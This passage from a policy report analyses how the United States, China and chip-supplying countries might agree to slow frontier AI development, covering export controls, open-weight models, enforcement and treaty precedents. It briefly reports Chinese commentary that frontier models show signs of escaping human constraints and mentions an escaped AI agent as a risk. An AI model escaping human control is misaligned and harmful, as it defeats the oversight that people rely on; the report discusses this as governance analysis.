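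The United States and China could slow the frontier now, but to hold the limit over time and keep newcomers from reaching the frontier, the coalition would also need the countries that supply the chips, making about six members in all. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state, but both already belong to APEC, where Taiwan participates as "Chinese Taipei".

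### Democracies first, the two leaders first, or everyone

| | Democracies first | United States and China first | Wide treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most | The United States and its chipmaking allies | The two leaders, who can each stop fearing the other | Countries with no frontier developer, which get a say |
| Who can defect | Any member; China is never bound | Either leader, or a third country that hosts their chips | Any member, and any country that stays out |
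| Dependence on Washington | Almost total | Shared equally with Beijing | Low for drafting a text, high for making it effective |

In June, Amodei proposed a version of the first design in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the democracies would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the repressive governments left outside.

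The June coalition had no speed limit. Amodei added one in September, but the two ideas fit together badly, because a government that expects a coalition to contain it has a reason to hurry. David Sacks estimated in June, as Moriarty reported, that the American lead was six to nine months. If the democracies halved their speed and China kept its current pace, that lead would be gone in 12 to 18 months.

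*America First*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that coordination among U.S. laboratories might be enough to slow everyone if foreign developers depend on American advances. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Nobody seems to have done this, although the result would settle much of the argument about whether Washington can safely move first.

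Other critics think a coalition of democracies is the wrong design, however large the lead. Alex Amadori argues that a coalition formed to win the race forces everyone to cut corners, and wants a worldwide restriction on development. An article from the Toda Peace Institute argues that governance cannot stop at the coalition's border if the risks are as large as Amodei believes. It calls for a special UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

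A UN process would have more legitimacy than either alternative, but it would be slow, and President Trump has rejected global rules for AI. A treaty signed by every country except the United States would leave out three-quarters of the computing power. The General Assembly could still sponsor work on verification, which would not bind any country.

An agreement that starts with the United States and China, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is the most promising design for an actual limit. It would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power, and only two governments would have to agree. Its weakness is that either government could end it alone. Democratic countries can adopt common tests and incident reports without waiting for such an agreement, since neither measure gives China an advantage.

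### What countries outside the two leaders might do

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI strength, to build frontier models together. Their memo comes from Oxford's AI governance initiative and a group of European, Canadian and Asian institutions. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, contributed to it.

The memo argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing its data or its access, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster more than $20 billion, so no bridge power could easily afford to stay at the frontier alone. Together, bridge powers would have more resources, including researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than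 the United States and China.

The proposal is still only a plan, and pooling budgets across a dozen governments is hard, but it is good evidence of what these countries want. If Washington and Beijing slowed their own companies and offered other countries nothing, the partnership would become more attractive because the frontier would be easier to reach. Scher and colleagues would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Guaranteed access would directly address the fear of dependency, provided that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw it in a trade dispute.

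The same partnership could help a pacing effort. If a multinational laboratory accepted inspection from its first day, inspectors could test verification on a real training run without putting any American or Chinese company's secrets at risk.

### What China has said about limits

Chinese officials describe the danger much as the July signatories do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo's closest match to the July request dates from 2023, when China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI campaigns for a halt and chose the quotations, so they show the most favourable side of China's position.

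Within days of the Hugging Face attack, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, blamed America's market-led approach for the incident (Zhong Yan, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong asked leading companies to proceed with caution, but insisted that the answer was to speed up governance while developing AI and never to refuse to develop it. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would accelerate AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site 凤凰网. Such standards could cover training as well as release, but they would not necessarily slow development.

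The strongest language came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the *Qiushi* essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also complained that technology keeps outrunning governance, which is almost exactly the July signatories' concern. But Qing Yuan's remedy was faster governance, with better tools for detecting risks and tracing flaws. Qing Yuan also called for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, and a capability threshold could be one of them.

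Readers disagree about how significant the essay is. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Chinese developers do not sound alarmed. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

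*Qiushi*'s website ran the passage about human survival again on 27 November, so the editors either had not been told to drop it or had ignored the instruction. Still, the sceptics are right that none of the 2026 Chinese official texts described here asks for slower development. The texts are stronger evidence that China would help build tools to detect and control dangerous AI than that it would accept a limit. Even on tools, Qing Yuan wants to begin with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These would build trust, but inspectors would learn little about data centres from them.

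Whether China would accept a limit also depends on how the limit is defined. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States at today's pace of progress. If both countries agree to halve their pace, China will reach each milestone 16 months after the United States instead of eight. If they agree instead on a common ceiling that starts at the American level and rises at half today's pace, China can continue at full pace until it catches up 16 months later. Chinese negotiators would presumably prefer the ceiling, and American negotiators the limit on pace. Neither government has publicly discussed the choice.

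### The dispute over chip controls

U.S. export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Anthropic's *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, released during the May summit in Beijing, argues that the democracies lead in computing power because of innovation and these controls. According to a summary by analysts at Fudan University, it also warns that Chinese laboratories could close most of the remaining gap in AI models through loopholes, chips rented abroad and distillation (training on the outputs of American models).

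Chinese executives have confirmed that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A Tencent vice-president made a similar complaint in 2025. Brookings reports that Chinese companies have responded by getting more out of each chip. That makes the controls less effective over time and any limit based only on compute harder to set.

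A government with a larger lead can slow down for longer before its rivals catch up. This is why Amodei supports both pacing and tighter export controls. In his November essay, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

The export controls also give Beijing a reason to refuse. Qing Yuan says that repeated unilateral controls, and the exclusive clubs that go with them, have eroded trust and held up joint risk assessment and work on military AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects the controls to a belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins. A Chinese official who thinks Washington holds that belief will suspect that any American limit is another way to stay ahead. Amodei's terms would strengthen that suspicion, because under them China would slow down without getting any of the chips it wants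 most.

Washington has not followed either argument consistently. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had already cleared certain chips for sale to China, but said it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to leap ahead. On 16 November, as Trump set out for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the export rules. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the new rule targets data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies rent chips they cannot import. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

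CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the 132-page rule gives companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licences. Officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The rule did not stop the two leaders from talking about AI guardrails three days later. It may have made a deeper agreement less likely, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

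The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the SI Dialogue with China, so the same department helps decide what to threaten China with and what to offer it. If Washington wanted to offer something, remote access to chips abroad would be the safest choice. The owner of a Malaysian data centre can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement and can let inspectors in, whereas nobody can take back chips already in Shenzhen. The November rule blocks such access, but the commerce secretary could allow it for selected buyers because the rule gives him wide discretion (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

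Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, depending on the order of events. Controls preserve the lead until there is a limit to verify. After that, China could be allowed to rent computing power for declared and inspected uses as a reward for keeping to the limit. This would still be risky, because China could serve customers with the rented computing power and use its other chips for research.

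### Open-weight models

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Its developer cannot recall it or stop a user from removing its safeguards. Even if two governments effectively restrain their companies, everyone else can build on the best open-weight model that anyone has released.

China's leading developers have made releasing open-weight models their strategy. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), points out that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu released open-weight models this summer that cost a fraction as much to run as comparable American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison in July. Meta has also released an open-weight model, so the issue is not limited to China.

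In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months for certain capabilities and by more than six months for released models in general. Sacks's estimate that China lags by six to nine months is a rough guide for 2026, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the gap is six months and only the closed developers halve their speed, open-weight models will catch up within a year, after which an agreement that excluded them would accomplish very little.

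A complete ban on open-weight releases would be a large concession for China and would be unpopular in countries that cannot afford American models. It would also deprive security teams of models that Chinese developers argue they can inspect and adapt for their own work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A narrower rule would delay the release of weights only above an agreed capability threshold, until tests show that defenders can cope. Inspectors would find part of this rule unusually easy to enforce because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but they could detect a violation this way only after the release.

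### Keeping the parties to their word

For the United States and China, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side starts racing again. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report show when that penalty is enough to deter cheating. Each month, a country gets 3 points if both pace, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Compared with pacing, a country that cheats gains one point a month until the other notices, then loses one point a month for the rest of the agreement. Over 24 months, a country comes out ahead by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than 12.

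This calculation can fail in two ways. Near a fixed end date, too little time is left for the punishment to hurt, so an agreement should keep renewing rather than expire on a known date. And if a few months of secret work were enough to build AI that gave one side a lasting advantage, later losses would hardly matter to it, so early detection would be far more valuable than heavy penalties.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice. If METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by almost 80 per cent in that time. A longer notice period in an AI agreement, with inspectors still in place, would give the other members more time to react. The agreement should also specify what happens to chips or access that a departing member received under it, because otherwise a country could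 join, collect the benefits and leave.

Sanctions work best against smaller countries. Scher and colleagues list trade penalties, visa bans and export controls as options. A coalition that included the chip suppliers could stop most newcomers by refusing to sell them chips. The United States and China would find it expensive to sanction each other. China showed that it can retaliate against American industry when it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in 2025.

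Scher and colleagues would also allow members to disrupt a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. The threat of disruption might deter a small country, but it is much more dangerous between nuclear powers, particularly if the victim could mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war or for an escaped AI agent. It does not belong in a pacing agreement, because ordinary violations would be a training run somewhat over the limit or a model deployed a few weeks early.

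### What earlier treaties can and cannot teach

The nuclear test bans are the nearest precedent for limiting the development of a technology without abolishing it. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they left those out, and most testing moved underground. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb the following year. A cap on large training runs could similarly push developers into research that inspectors cannot see, while countries outside the agreement continue their own large runs.

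The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty resembles pacing more closely, because it let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing underground but capped each explosion at 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviets for years of breaking the cap, partly because the rock under the two countries' test sites carries shock waves differently, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

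An AI training run cannot be detected the way a nuclear test can, by the shaking of the ground thousands of kilometres away. Nuclear weapons laboratories also learned to replace some tests with computer simulations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a poor model for a wide treaty because it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The U.S. Senate voted it down in 1999, and it is still not in force 30 years after it was first signed.

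Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power, much as a pacing coalition might offer access to AI. The system has caught violations but also missed some. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

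These safeguards would be hard to transfer to AI because they mainly bind countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, do not have to accept the same inspections, yet they are the two countries a pacing agreement would most need to inspect. IAEA inspectors also measure a physical material, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. A trained model has no equivalent quantity to measure, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place.

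The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best record. Its members may not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and poorer countries received extra time and a fund to pay their costs. Every UN member eventually joined. Members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty. A pacing agreement would need such a procedure because better algorithms would make its thresholds obsolete. The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that someone was again producing a banned chemical. The production was later traced largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

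The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes. No substitute for a more capable AI model would satisfy a government afraid of losing a race, and a secret model would not show up in air samples, as banned chemicals can. The protocol's trade and voting rules are worth copying, but its near-universal success is a poor guide to how well a pacing agreement would do.

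### Building the tools before any treaty

The United States has supported an international effort of this kind before. From 1959, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for the seismology needed to detect underground nuclear tests. The programme put standard instruments in about 120 stations in some 60 countries. In 1976, diplomats in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to design a worldwide monitoring network, 20 years before the comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature. This work did not commit the United States to stop testing, but it meant that governments had much of the equipment to verify a limit when they wanted one.

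An AI version would first need someone in charge. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the natural choice for measuring capabilities, but it has little experience with tamper-proof hardware. The Energy Department's laboratories have decades of experience with such hardware from verifying nuclear treaties. The president could make one official responsible for both the measurement and the hardware. The White House science office would be an awkward choice, partly because its director, Michael Kratsios, opposes global governance. Also, since 2011, Congress has attached a clause to spending bills that bars the office from working bilaterally with China unless it first certifies that no sensitive technology will leak.

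The programme would also need more money than CAISSI has. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a testbed of 1,000 chips would cost around $31 million, excluding the building, electricity and staff. That is three times CAISSI's annual budget, but a small fraction of the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation. A testbed this large could show whether network taps and power meters still work across dozens of racks instead of one.

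Congress might find such spending easier to approve if it is useful whether or not anyone slows AI development. Devices that show what a chip is doing would also help catch smugglers and thieves, and better tests would help any government that buys AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended measures of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their response to the July statement. They found that the case for rapid progress towards automated research had some empirical support.

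Britain, Singapore, Japan and South Korea already have institutes that could share the work. China also has one, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is outside the international testing network. American testers would have to reach it through the SI Dialogue. They would also need permission from the U.S. government, since explaining a controlled technology to a Chinese engineer can count as an export.

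The partners would have to agree early on what kinds of information to share, because agreeing during a dispute would be much harder. Statistical methods and designs for monitoring devices could be public, because both sides have to trust them. Test questions should stay among the testers, or developers will train their models to pass. A government that finds instructions for building a weapon, or details of an unpatched software flaw, should keep them to itself and share only the test result with the others.

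A first joint exercise could avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. American and Chinese testers can both download it, so neither side would have to reveal a secret model. They could run the same public tests separately, compare their scores and work out why they differ, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024.
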